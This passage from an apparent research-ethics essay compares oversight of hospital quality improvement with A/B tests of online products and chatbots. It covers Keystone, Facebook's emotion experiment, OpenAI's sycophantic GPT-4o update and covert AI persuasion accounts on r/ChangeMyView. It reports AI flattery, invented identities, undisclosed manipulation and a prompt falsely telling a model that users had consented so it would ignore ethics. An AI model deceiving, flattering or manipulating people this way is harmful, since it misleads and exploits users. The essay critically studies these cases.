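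Baily and colleagues wanted to start by asking what would make a quality project ethical and who should check, rather than whether it is research. In a shorter version of their report, Lynn and others answer that a patient's consent to treatment covers quality projects of minimal risk, and that anything riskier needs specific consent. They say review should be part of the ordinary supervision of clinical care and match the level of risk.

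OHRP gave its own test on 30 July 2008, in a letter to Pronovost that is still on the HHS website. Pronovost wanted to take the programme to other states and study how hospitals implemented it. Ivor Pritchard, OHRP's acting director, told him to ask whether each hospital was adopting the programme for a research purpose, or altering or controlling it to answer a research question. If neither was true, the programme itself was quality improvement, and only the collection of data could be research. On that basis, none of the new work needed IRB approval. The hospitals were adopting the programme because they believed in it, Johns Hopkins would receive only totals that identified no one, and the staff surveys would be anonymous and therefore exempt.

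Patients in the new states would get the same five procedures as patients in Michigan, and Johns Hopkins would again study their infection rates. The main difference was the hospital leaders' intent, and the leaders knew which stated intent would spare them the paperwork. The part of the test about altering or controlling a programme is better because an outsider can check it.

*Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* (Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues, 2018) uses a trial in two Norwegian hospitals as its main example. Researchers there introduced a surgical safety checklist and randomized the order in which five surgical specialties adopted it. The local ethics committee called this service improvement, because it used routine anonymous data, and asked for no further approval. By OHRP's test it was research, because the researchers controlled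 when each specialty got the checklist. Goldstein and colleagues also think the committee was wrong, because the surgeons were research participants.

In questions and answers posted in 2009, OHRP said that an intention to publish does not turn quality improvement into research, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish the results.

### Oversight that follows risk

Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and several colleagues concluded that it was a mistake to look for a better dividing line. They argued that in a "learning health care system", where hospitals constantly study their own care and change it in response, the label "research" is a poor guide to how much danger or trouble a patient faces. Hospitals use treatments that nobody has properly tested without any board reviewing them, while a board may spend months on a study that changes nothing a patient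 would notice. In a 2014 commentary reported by Applied Clinical Trials, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass complained that current practice overprotects people from harmless research and underprotects them from medical errors. Beauchamp's view carries some weight because he had helped write the Belmont Report.

Their alternative is to ask what an activity adds to a patient's risks and burdens, and whether it affects anything the patient cares about, whatever its organisers call it. In the scheme Goldstein and colleagues describe, an oversight panel would answer those questions. A project that posed minimal risk and did not infringe patients' values could become part of ordinary care without specific consent, and the hospital would tell the public that it runs such projects.

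In teaching slides for the NIH, Miller summarized one of their examples. A computer randomly assigns patients to one of two approved drugs for high blood pressure, and the doctor can overrule it. Patients know in advance that the clinic does this kind of study, but they consent only to treatment, not to the research. Many people would find this harder to accept than Keystone, because a patient might reasonably want to know that a computer chose the drug at random. In 2014 Miller, who had defended Keystone's lack of consent, proposed with Scott Kim that doctors ask patients for consent to such trials during the ordinary consultation, which would take a few minutes and require no long form.

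Goldstein and colleagues call the learning-system argument the most persuasive of those they examined, but reject it. The argument holds that patients have a duty to help improve care, and they see no compelling reason why someone who came to hospital for treatment should owe this. They worry about staff, since a study might show that some are doing substandard work. They also note that the scheme conflicts with existing regulations, and that changing the Common Rule can take more than a decade. They would keep the distinction between research and practice and have a committee review all research, with light review for low-risk studies. The committee could waive consent for a change to the system that poses only minimal risk and that people cannot reasonably avoid.

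The objection about duty is a good one, but oversight can be based on risk even if nobody owes the hospital anything. A harder problem is that somebody has to estimate the risk before the project starts. The label "research" or "quality improvement" is crude, but an outsider can at least check for a protocol and a hypothesis. Estimating risk takes judgement, and a hospital that does it alone will tend to find its own projects safe. Independent review would therefore matter more if oversight were based on risk.

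### What carries over to AI, and where the comparison fails

A technology company could adopt the Hastings Center's definition of quality improvement almost unchanged, because product teams also make systematic, data-guided changes to improve their own service. Some clinics already introduce AI tools as quality improvement. The label has the same weaknesses when applied to AI as in health care generally.

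Suppose a university and a company each test a chatbot that advises people on housing and disability benefits. Both receive federal money, so funding does not affect which test needs review. The university adds a line telling users to confirm every deadline with the benefits office, counts missed deadlines before and after, and hopes to publish the results. This test is research, though it could hardly hurt anyone. The company switches half of its customers to an untried model and tells nobody the results. If it can pass this off as product improvement, no board reviews the test, even though a family could lose its rent money if the chatbot invents a deadline.

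Publication is not OHRP's criterion, but the complaint about Keystone followed the published paper, and OHRP drew part of its evidence from the researchers' articles. If the researchers had not published, the infections would have fallen just the same and probably nobody would have complained. Measuring harm puts developers at a similar disadvantage. A developer that carefully studies whether an update harms people with depression has more to explain than one that ships the same update and looks only at its ratings, because a study with a hypothesis and outcome data looks like research.

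Keystone showed two of the Hastings Center's signs of research, outsiders and outside money, but it had no new treatment and no random assignment. OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI tested a new version of the model on its own users, in an A/B test that assigned them to versions at random. If the signs that concern patients matter most, there was a stronger case for reviewing the chatbot test.

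The comparison with Keystone also fails here. Miller and Emanuel's defence relied on the hospitals being free to adopt the procedures without a study, and on the procedures being unable to make patients worse off than standard care. A company testing a new model can usually claim the same freedom, but it cannot claim the same safety, because a model that has just come out of training has no safety record. In an answer reproduced in University Hospitals' *QI projects FAQ*, OHRP similarly said that a medical project may be research if it introduces an "untested clinical intervention" partly to gather evidence on how well it works.

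Even when a hospital skips research review, its doctors and nurses are licensed and owe duties to patients, who have agreed to be treated. Lynn and others could propose leaving quality improvement to clinical supervision because hospitals already have it. A company that runs a general chatbot has no equivalent supervision, and its users have agreed only to terms of service.

The company can also rarely say that asking for consent is impracticable. Asking is hard in an intensive care unit, where everyone shares the same routines and many patients are too ill to discuss them, but a chatbot company can ask each user before switching models and leave anyone who declines on the old one.

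Some AI tests do resemble Keystone. A developer might add a well-supported safeguard to a chatbot that people already use, such as showing a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide, and count how many people call. It would be reasonable to run such a test with a quick independent check and without individual consent. The check would still be useful because, as Baily warned about hospitals, a change that works where nursing is good can harm patients on a short-staffed ward, and a crisis line could likewise harm users if nobody answers it at night.

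## A/B tests on the users of online products and chatbots

Between May and September 2026, the makers of a sales chatbot called Javo tested it on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites selling such things as sofas, hotel rooms and language courses. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the company's own paper on the trial, reports that software converted each visitor's identifier into a number, which determined the version of the site that person saw on every visit. On most of the sites, a fifth of the visitors got no chatbot, two-fifths got Javo, and two-fifths got a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, in an identical chat window. Because the assignment was random, a difference in spending too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. Visitors who could chat to Javo brought in 10% more revenue on average than visitors with no chatbot, give or take about five percentage points. The websites'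 owners agreed to the experiment in writing, while the visitors had privacy notices.

Companies routinely run A/B tests like this one. Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks on advertisements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014). Companies regard such tests as product improvement, which is not research under the usual reading of the Common Rule. They also have to show users some version of the product, and a bad change does less damage if only one user in a hundred gets it. This seems a good defence of tests like Google's.

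### Facebook's experiment with emotions

The best-known dispute about an A/B test began in June 2014, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published an experiment on Facebook users. The following month, the journal's editor-in-chief attached a formal warning to it, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). The researchers, Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, both then at Cornell University, wanted to know whether moods can spread between people through text alone.

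The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Facebook's software already chose which of their friends' posts to show in the News Feed, where people mostly read them. During the experiment, it also left out some posts containing a positive word for one group, and some containing a negative word for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time that person loaded the feed. The post was still visible on the friend's own page, and the experiment did not affect private messages. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Separate control groups were needed because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding positive posts removed much more of the feed.

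The researchers then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote about 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand, and slightly more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size that researchers commonly call "small".

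It is therefore hard to argue that the experiment hurt the typical user. But the researchers mention only one condition for inclusion, viewing Facebook in English, so someone with severe depression was as likely as anyone else to see fewer of their friends' cheerful posts for a week.

People were outraged mainly because users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and because no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a part of the digital social research textbook Bit by Bit. The researchers wrote that users gave informed consent for the research by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone does when opening an account. This plainly did not meet the Belmont Report's standard, because the policy told users nothing about this study and gave them no way to leave it. In January 2012 the policy did not contain the word "research", which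 Facebook added that May.

Cornell's IRB considered only whether the project was Cornell's responsibility. The board decided it was not, so it never weighed the risks to users.

Verma agreed that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not prevent the Cornell researchers from using Facebook's data. But the journal's policy requires adherence to the rule, and Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

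A few weeks later, OkCupid announced that it experimented on people too. It had presented 30% matches as 90% matches to test whether its formula worked or whether people got on because they had been told they would. It gave them the correct figure afterwards. Unlike Facebook, which had hidden some true things from its users for a week, OkCupid told its users something false about a person they might go on to date.

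### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, thinks that much of the anger about A/B tests rests on a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". People object when an organisation compares A with B, but not when it gives everyone A, or everyone B, without testing either. Yet a person who gets B in the experiment is treated the same as if the organisation had chosen B for everyone, and the organisation doesn't ask for their consent in either case.

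One of her examples is Pearson Education, which tested encouraging messages in its teaching software by showing them to students at some schools and not at others. The press condemned the test. If Pearson had added the messages for everyone without testing them, probably nobody would have objected, but the software would have got worse, because the students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

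In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read one short story about a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first story, drawn from the Keystone debate, a hospital director wants to reduce catheter infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. In one version the director prints the precautions on doctors' badges, and in another the director puts them on posters. In the remaining versions the director runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but 2.74 for the experiment.

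The team found the same pattern, with smaller gaps, in stories about genetic testing, self-driving cars, pension plans, recruiting health workers, relieving poverty and teachers' well-being, but no clear gap in a story about basic income. They also tried to rule out the possibility that people objected because they thought one option was better and felt sorry for whoever missed out. In another story, a doctor prescribes every patient "drug A", prescribes every patient "drug B", or assigns the two at random. Readers had no reason to prefer either drug, but still rated the experiment almost a standard deviation lower than giving every patient the same one. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

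Participants also explained their ratings, and the team analysed the explanations from four of the experiments. Among those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, but fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy did. About a quarter of those who had read about an experiment objected to "playing with lives", using "guinea pigs" or the like, compared with one of the 791 who had read about a policy.

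Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In their six studies, people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When people disliked one of the policies, they also disliked the experiment, but somewhat less than they disliked the policy.

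Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) also argue, in *Experimentation Aversion*, that Meyer's team made the wrong comparison. Suppose 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Serving everyone either the dairy dessert or the peanut dessert upsets 30% of them. Assigning the desserts at random upsets 60%, because each of these guests might get the one they cannot eat, though none of them objects to experiments. An experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so the critics estimated this by pairing ratings from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The critics thought the other two scenarios, about the hospital and the drugs, had design faults. In the hospital experiment,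 for example, the director knows of two ways to prevent deaths but gives each patient only one, for no stated reason.

Meyer's team then ran the comparison the critics had asked for. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people rated both policies and the experiment side by side. In four of the five scenarios, all except the one about self-driving cars, the experiment scored below even the policy each person liked least. Across the scenarios, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general aversion to being experimented on.

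Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, doubted that the effect holds beyond the original studies. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mažar's team had reproduced the effect when they repeated the original study exactly, and had lost it only in versions that changed several things at once. A sizeable minority of people probably do dislike experiments as such, at least in some settings, and the wording of the scenario probably matters a lot. None of Meyer's nine scenarios involved a chatbot.

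### What the argument proves

Meyer's argument does not depend on how many people share the illusion. If it would be fine to give everyone A, and fine to give everyone B, it is hard to see what could be wrong with assigning people to A or B at random, which also lets somebody find out which version is better. I expect most critics of A/B testing would accept this once they had thought about the poster and the badge.

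The argument works only if both versions are acceptable. Meyer and colleagues chose policies that people had mostly rated as appropriate, so their scenarios met this condition. They also list the OkCupid experiment among the controversies that fit their pattern, but it doesn't fit well, because telling every user that their bad matches were excellent would be wrong, and so telling some of them is wrong too. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about lying to customers. The Facebook experiment is less clear-cut, but a company that permanently hid cheerful posts from everybody would probably face complaints, whether or not it measured the results.

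The argument also does not justify keeping users uninformed. Meyer's participants asked for consent or notice when they read about an experiment, but not when they read about a policy. An organisation could remove this inconsistency by telling people in both cases. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy.

A recent episode supports both sides. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that the users were largely to blame, before it acknowledged its own mistakes. This was not an experiment, so Meyer could fairly point out that changes made outside an experiment can do as much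 damage as those made in one. But knowing what had changed would have saved the users a good deal of trouble.

### Power and manipulation

Other critics care less about randomization than about who controls it. James Grimmelmann, who complained to Maryland's attorney general about the Facebook and OkCupid experiments, wrote in 2014 that the study itself was less of a problem than the low standards people apply to Facebook and other digital manipulators. On this view, it is a poor defence to say that Facebook adjusts the feed every day anyway, because those daily adjustments may be worrying too. The technology researcher danah boyd likewise thought the anger was really about the company's power over what people see, and that the study had given them something definite to be angry about.

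Blake Hallinan, Jed Brubaker and Casey Fiesler later studied public comments on news stories about the experiment. Some commenters were shocked to learn that they had been living in a laboratory, and some feared that a company able to shift moods could also shift votes. Others replied that anyone who uses a free service should expect this. Expectations matter because people can accept a practice only if they know about it, and many users apparently did not know that Facebook filtered their feed.

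In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer argues that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs the company or hospital. That is true, and experiments sometimes prove these leaders wrong, but the leaders still choose which versions to test and how to measure success. An A/B test that counts clicks will find the version with the most clicks, even if users would rather have spent their time on something else.

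### The chatbot update that won its test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had won its A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They report that engineers made many candidate versions, chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone also tested HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but the company set aside the team's unease.

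The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. It then judged the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will also please them in the test, so the company could learn little from the good result about whether the model was pleasing users in a healthy way.

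A/B tests can also miss rare harms. After releasing a newer model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and the average rating would hardly change even if a new version made all seven worse. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

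Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It would be wrong to blame these crises on the A/B test, or even on HH, which was the default for only a few days. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it. This supports Meyer's point, since the users who stayed on the old version were not safe either, and skipping the test would have protected nobody. However, the case also shows that a version can be harmful even when the people who tried it liked it.

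The people in the test had no way of knowing that their chatbot differed from anyone else's. Once everybody had HH, users compared their experiences in public, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw it. A secret test gives up the check that users can provide when they know about a change.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and would announce even subtle updates. An announcement at launch comes too late for the people in the test. The opt-in "alpha" phase would help if the company used it in more than "some cases". Commercial pressure continued, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

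### Unreleased models on ranking sites

Developers also test unreleased models on public ranking sites, the best known of which began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. OpenAI entered GPT-4o there under a joke name in the spring of 2024, before announcing it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues counted 27 private model versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4.

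These trials hide more from users than an ordinary A/B test does, since even the developer's name is secret, but they raise fewer problems of consent. People visit the site to compare unknown models, they see two answers instead of one, and they can go back to their usual chatbot. A clear notice that some models are unreleased, and that the developers may see what visitors type, would address most of the remaining problems. The more serious complaint is that a developer who enters many versions and publishes only the best score misleads everyone who relies on the ranking, but that concerns honest advertising and has little to do with research ethics.

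The votes have the same weakness as OpenAI's ratings. Visitors vote for the answer they like at first sight, so a developer who tunes a model to win votes may end up with another model like HH.

### Changes that differ in kind from a button colour

Many A/B tests on chatbots need neither consent nor ethics review, including some that make people furious. In April 2026 Anthropic tested restricting Claude Code to its more expensive subscriptions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this was clearly a bad idea, and blamed a culture of testing in which even bad ideas are worth trying in case the results are surprising. But the test didn't need consent or review, because customers can see a price, complain about it and switch to a competitor, as some threatened to do.

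The Javo trial is a little further along, because its chatbot tries to persuade people to buy things and visitors may not notice how well it is working. Still, the company told them in the chat window that they were talking to an AI. It also tracked returns, cancellations and complaints as well as sales, which gave it some chance of noticing customers who regretted their purchases. The disclosure probably reduced sales. Tannenbaum cites an earlier experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to tell customers, and it would be unwise to leave that decision entirely to them.

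People cannot easily tell when a chatbot's tone or persuasion is affecting them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and others with a neutral one. Their judgments moved in the direction the first chatbot pushed, and had moved further two weeks later. They did not notice the attempt, and they rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. The sample is small, and few companies would give a chatbot such instructions on purpose. But an A/B test that relied on users' ratings would have found no difference between the two chatbots, even though one was changing people's moral views.

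Dependence is harder still, because it can look like success on a company's usual measures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and remained so two weeks after they started again. They also spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect is not confined to people looking for a companion. The effects are modest, and the study did not compare versions of a chatbot. Even so, a version that brings people back every day might make some of them lonelier, and a company that measured only daily use would judge it the better version.

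For changes like these, a company should ask users for consent first. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* takes a similar position on health campaigns. It treats most A/B tests of messages as minimal risk, but for sensitive topics, or tactics that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, it prefers a setting where researchers can get consent or at least explain the experiment afterwards.

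Testing only on volunteers has two drawbacks, both of which medical researchers have dealt with for decades. Someone who signs up to try new chatbots probably likes chatbots, and may enjoy a flattering one more than most people would. Telling people what a test is looking for can also spoil it. A company could tell users that it is comparing conversational styles for a month, without revealing who has which style, and explain the rest at the end. OpenAI did something similar in late 2024, when it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT every day. The study measured how users fared mentally and socially, which OpenAI's A/B tests of HH did not, and found that the heaviest users fared worst on average.

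Consent works least well for people in crisis. A company might want to compare two ways for a chatbot to respond to someone who talks about suicide, but it cannot sensibly ask that person for consent at that moment. It could ask users in advance, when they are well, but many of those who later need help will have ignored the question. Never testing such responses would be worse, since the company has to choose one of them anyway. Independent review therefore matters more than consent in these tests. Before the test starts, someone with clinical knowledge and no stake in the product should check that both responses are at least as safe as the current one, and should have the power to stop the test if either proves less safe.

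## Consent, deception and waiver: covert AI tests on Reddit users and patients

Some tests stop working once people know about them. A researcher testing whether a chatbot can pass as a human and change minds on an online forum would learn little if they announced the plan there first. Under the Common Rule, either a review board must waive or alter the consent requirement for such a study, or the study must qualify for an exemption for harmless interventions on people who agree in advance to be misled.

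### What a board must find before it waives consent

To waive consent, the board must document that the study meets all five conditions listed in the eCFR. The same conditions apply if the board only lets researchers leave out part of the usual information, such as the study's true purpose. SACHRP explained how to interpret four of the conditions in a 2008 letter to the HHS secretary. The letter is advisory, but the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia still refers its researchers to it.

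The risk must be minimal. SACHRP wants boards to estimate it for the people who will be in the study, taking into account how vulnerable they are. A message that would merely annoy most people might therefore be too risky in a support group for abuse survivors.

The research must also be impracticable to carry out without the waiver, so difficulty getting consent is not enough. SACHRP accepts a waiver where knowing the purpose would bias people's responses, or where studying only those who agree would skew the results. It doesn't accept cost, speed or convenience as the sole reason, and it wants researchers to justify not studying people who can consent.

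If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers must show that they could not practicably carry it out with the identities removed. The revised rule added this condition, so SACHRP's letter does not cover it.

The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. SACHRP tells boards to check whether another law gives people a right to be asked, and whether the people in the study would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. One example it gives is research on placentas, which have special meaning in some cultures. A community might feel wronged by such research even though it poses no physical risk.

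Finally, researchers must give people further information afterwards "whenever appropriate", which usually means debriefing them about what really happened. Under this wording, a board can decide that no debriefing is needed. SACHRP was thinking particularly of studies that deceive people, and thought debriefing might be ethically required in some of them.

In 2008 none of this applied to products that the FDA regulates, because the agency had no equivalent waiver. It has since adopted five matching criteria for minimal-risk clinical investigations, so a minimal-risk trial of a medical chatbot could now qualify for a waiver too.

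The Common Rule also has a looser waiver that could matter for AI in government. If state or local officials run or approve a study of a public benefit programme, the board can waive consent even when the risk is more than minimal, as long as it finds that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The board must still judge the risks reasonable before approving the study, but the waiver seems too generous for a trial like that of the benefits chatbot.

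### Deception that people agree to

The exemption for brief, harmless tasks, which the rule calls "benign behavioral interventions", also requires that researchers have no reason to think people will find the activity offensive or embarrassing, or that it will do them lasting harm. The researchers must either record the answers anonymously, collect only answers that could not damage anyone if they leaked, or have a board check the privacy arrangements.

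Researchers can deceive people under this exemption only if those people have agreed to it after being told that the study will leave them unaware of its nature or purpose, or mislead them about it. People don't know what the deception is, but they can refuse to take part. The exemption does not require a debriefing. A waiver can permit deception that nobody agreed to, but the board must then consider whether to debrief people.

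Much research on persuasive chatbots could qualify for the exemption. For example, a researcher could invite adults to discuss tax policy online for 20 minutes, warn them that the study may mislead them about who they are talking to, and have a chatbot play the other person. A study that gave people an AI companion for a month would not qualify, because it isn't brief and may not be harmless.

### The secret accounts on r/ChangeMyView

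r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with almost four million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates with AI-powered accounts and told nobody. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains that earlier experiments on AI persuasion had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew that someone was watching them. The researchers wanted to measure persuasion in the real world.

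Their software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, AI models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could use them. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 replies to each post, compared them in a knockout tournament with an AI judge, and published the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

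The draft covers 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478 after excluding those that had since been deleted. Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with just under 3% for human commenters. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of about 8%. The draft's higher figures are probably due in large part to the exclusion of deleted posts.

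The accounts also used false identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and gave his age and the woman's. Another, according to The Decoder, claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. The researchers said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

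Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, and in 46% it referred to someone else's, such as their religion or politics. About two-thirds of the comments did at least one of these. An AI model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of the identity labels by hand. Many of the invented identities were mild ("I work in tech"), but the accounts clearly invented them routinely, and the experimenters' checks had let them through.

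The false testimony also weakens the study as science. A rape survivor's testimony can persuade people when an argument would not, so nobody can tell how much of the accounts' success came from good arguments and how much from false testimony. Jaidka and Ahmed could not separate the two either, because the archive does not record which comment belonged to which condition.

### Advice that nobody had to follow

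According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university gave a different account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and they told participants nothing while the study ran.

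The moderators also say the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it. Under the Common Rule, researchers must wait for the review board to review such a change unless they need to remove an immediate hazard. A US board could also have rejected the study.

When the researchers prompted a model to infer users' traits, they told it that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The researchers knew that this claim of consent was false, which makes the lack of consent look worse, whatever their reason for including it.

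The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit also improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

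The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that the committee could not block publication, and that blocking it would be disproportionate anyway because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Within days, the researchers chose not to publish. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

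### Whether the study could have had a waiver

The Common Rule does not normally govern a Swiss university's research, but its conditions are a good test of whether the secrecy was justified.

The university's claim that the risk was minimal has some basis. People on Reddit argue with strangers every day, and some of those strangers lie. One more deceptive reply posed little danger to someone who had posted about tipping in restaurants. But the accounts also joined discussions of sexual violence, where some of the people posting are likely to be survivors. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, told her followers that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers could easily have avoided such subjects, and a board might then have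 accepted the risk.

The researchers' strongest argument for a waiver is that getting consent was impracticable. They wanted to measure how people respond when they do not suspect an AI, and asking for consent would have made them suspect one. But SACHRP judges practicability against the aims in the study's plan, which researchers write themselves, so anyone who sets out to study unsuspecting people makes consent impracticable by definition. A board should therefore press hard on SACHRP's other point, that researchers must justify not using people who can consent.

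The condition on identifiable information may not apply, because the posts were public and many Redditors use pseudonyms. If it did apply, the researchers could argue that they needed each person's history to test personalization. But the personalized replies did barely better than the generic ones, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

The study fails the condition on rights and welfare. SACHRP tells boards to ask whether people would object if they knew, and the forum already banned undisclosed AI. Its moderators say they would have refused permission.

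The debriefing was also poor. The researchers told the moderators, who then had to tell everyone else. A member persuaded by an invented survivor would find out only by seeing the announcement and checking the list of accounts.

### Other ways to measure persuasion

The researchers defended themselves on Reddit. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes them as saying that "an unaware setting was necessary", because experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they do not suspect persuasion. They added that people would be just as unaware if bad actors targeted them. Both points are true. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the newspaper that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but thought the case showed why researchers should engage with communities when planning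 a study.

The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum. In that sort of study, a model writes replies to old posts, and people who have agreed to act as raters judge how persuasive the replies are. Nobody deceives the original posters. But the raters are judging arguments that somebody else asked for, and they know they are taking part in a test, so their scores may not accurately predict whether the posters would have changed their minds.

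The researchers could have got much closer to real conditions without deceiving people who had not agreed to it. They could have recruited Redditors and told them that, at some point in the next three months, a study might mislead them about who was replying to their posts. Volunteers would probably be more suspicious than other people, especially at first, so if AI accounts still persuaded them, that would be stronger evidence that the accounts could persuade unsuspecting users. The researchers could also have barred the AI accounts from using invented identities, which would have made the results easier to interpret.

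If the threat from covert accounts is the reason for the research, the platform's defences deserve testing too. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, according to The Washington Post. Users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, according to the draft. Reddit's automatic systems may therefore have been better than its users at detecting the accounts. The researchers could have tested this with the agreement of Reddit's managers, much as companies hire people to try to break into their computers, but they would still have had to justify the test to the users who read the comments.

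### Koko and Therabot

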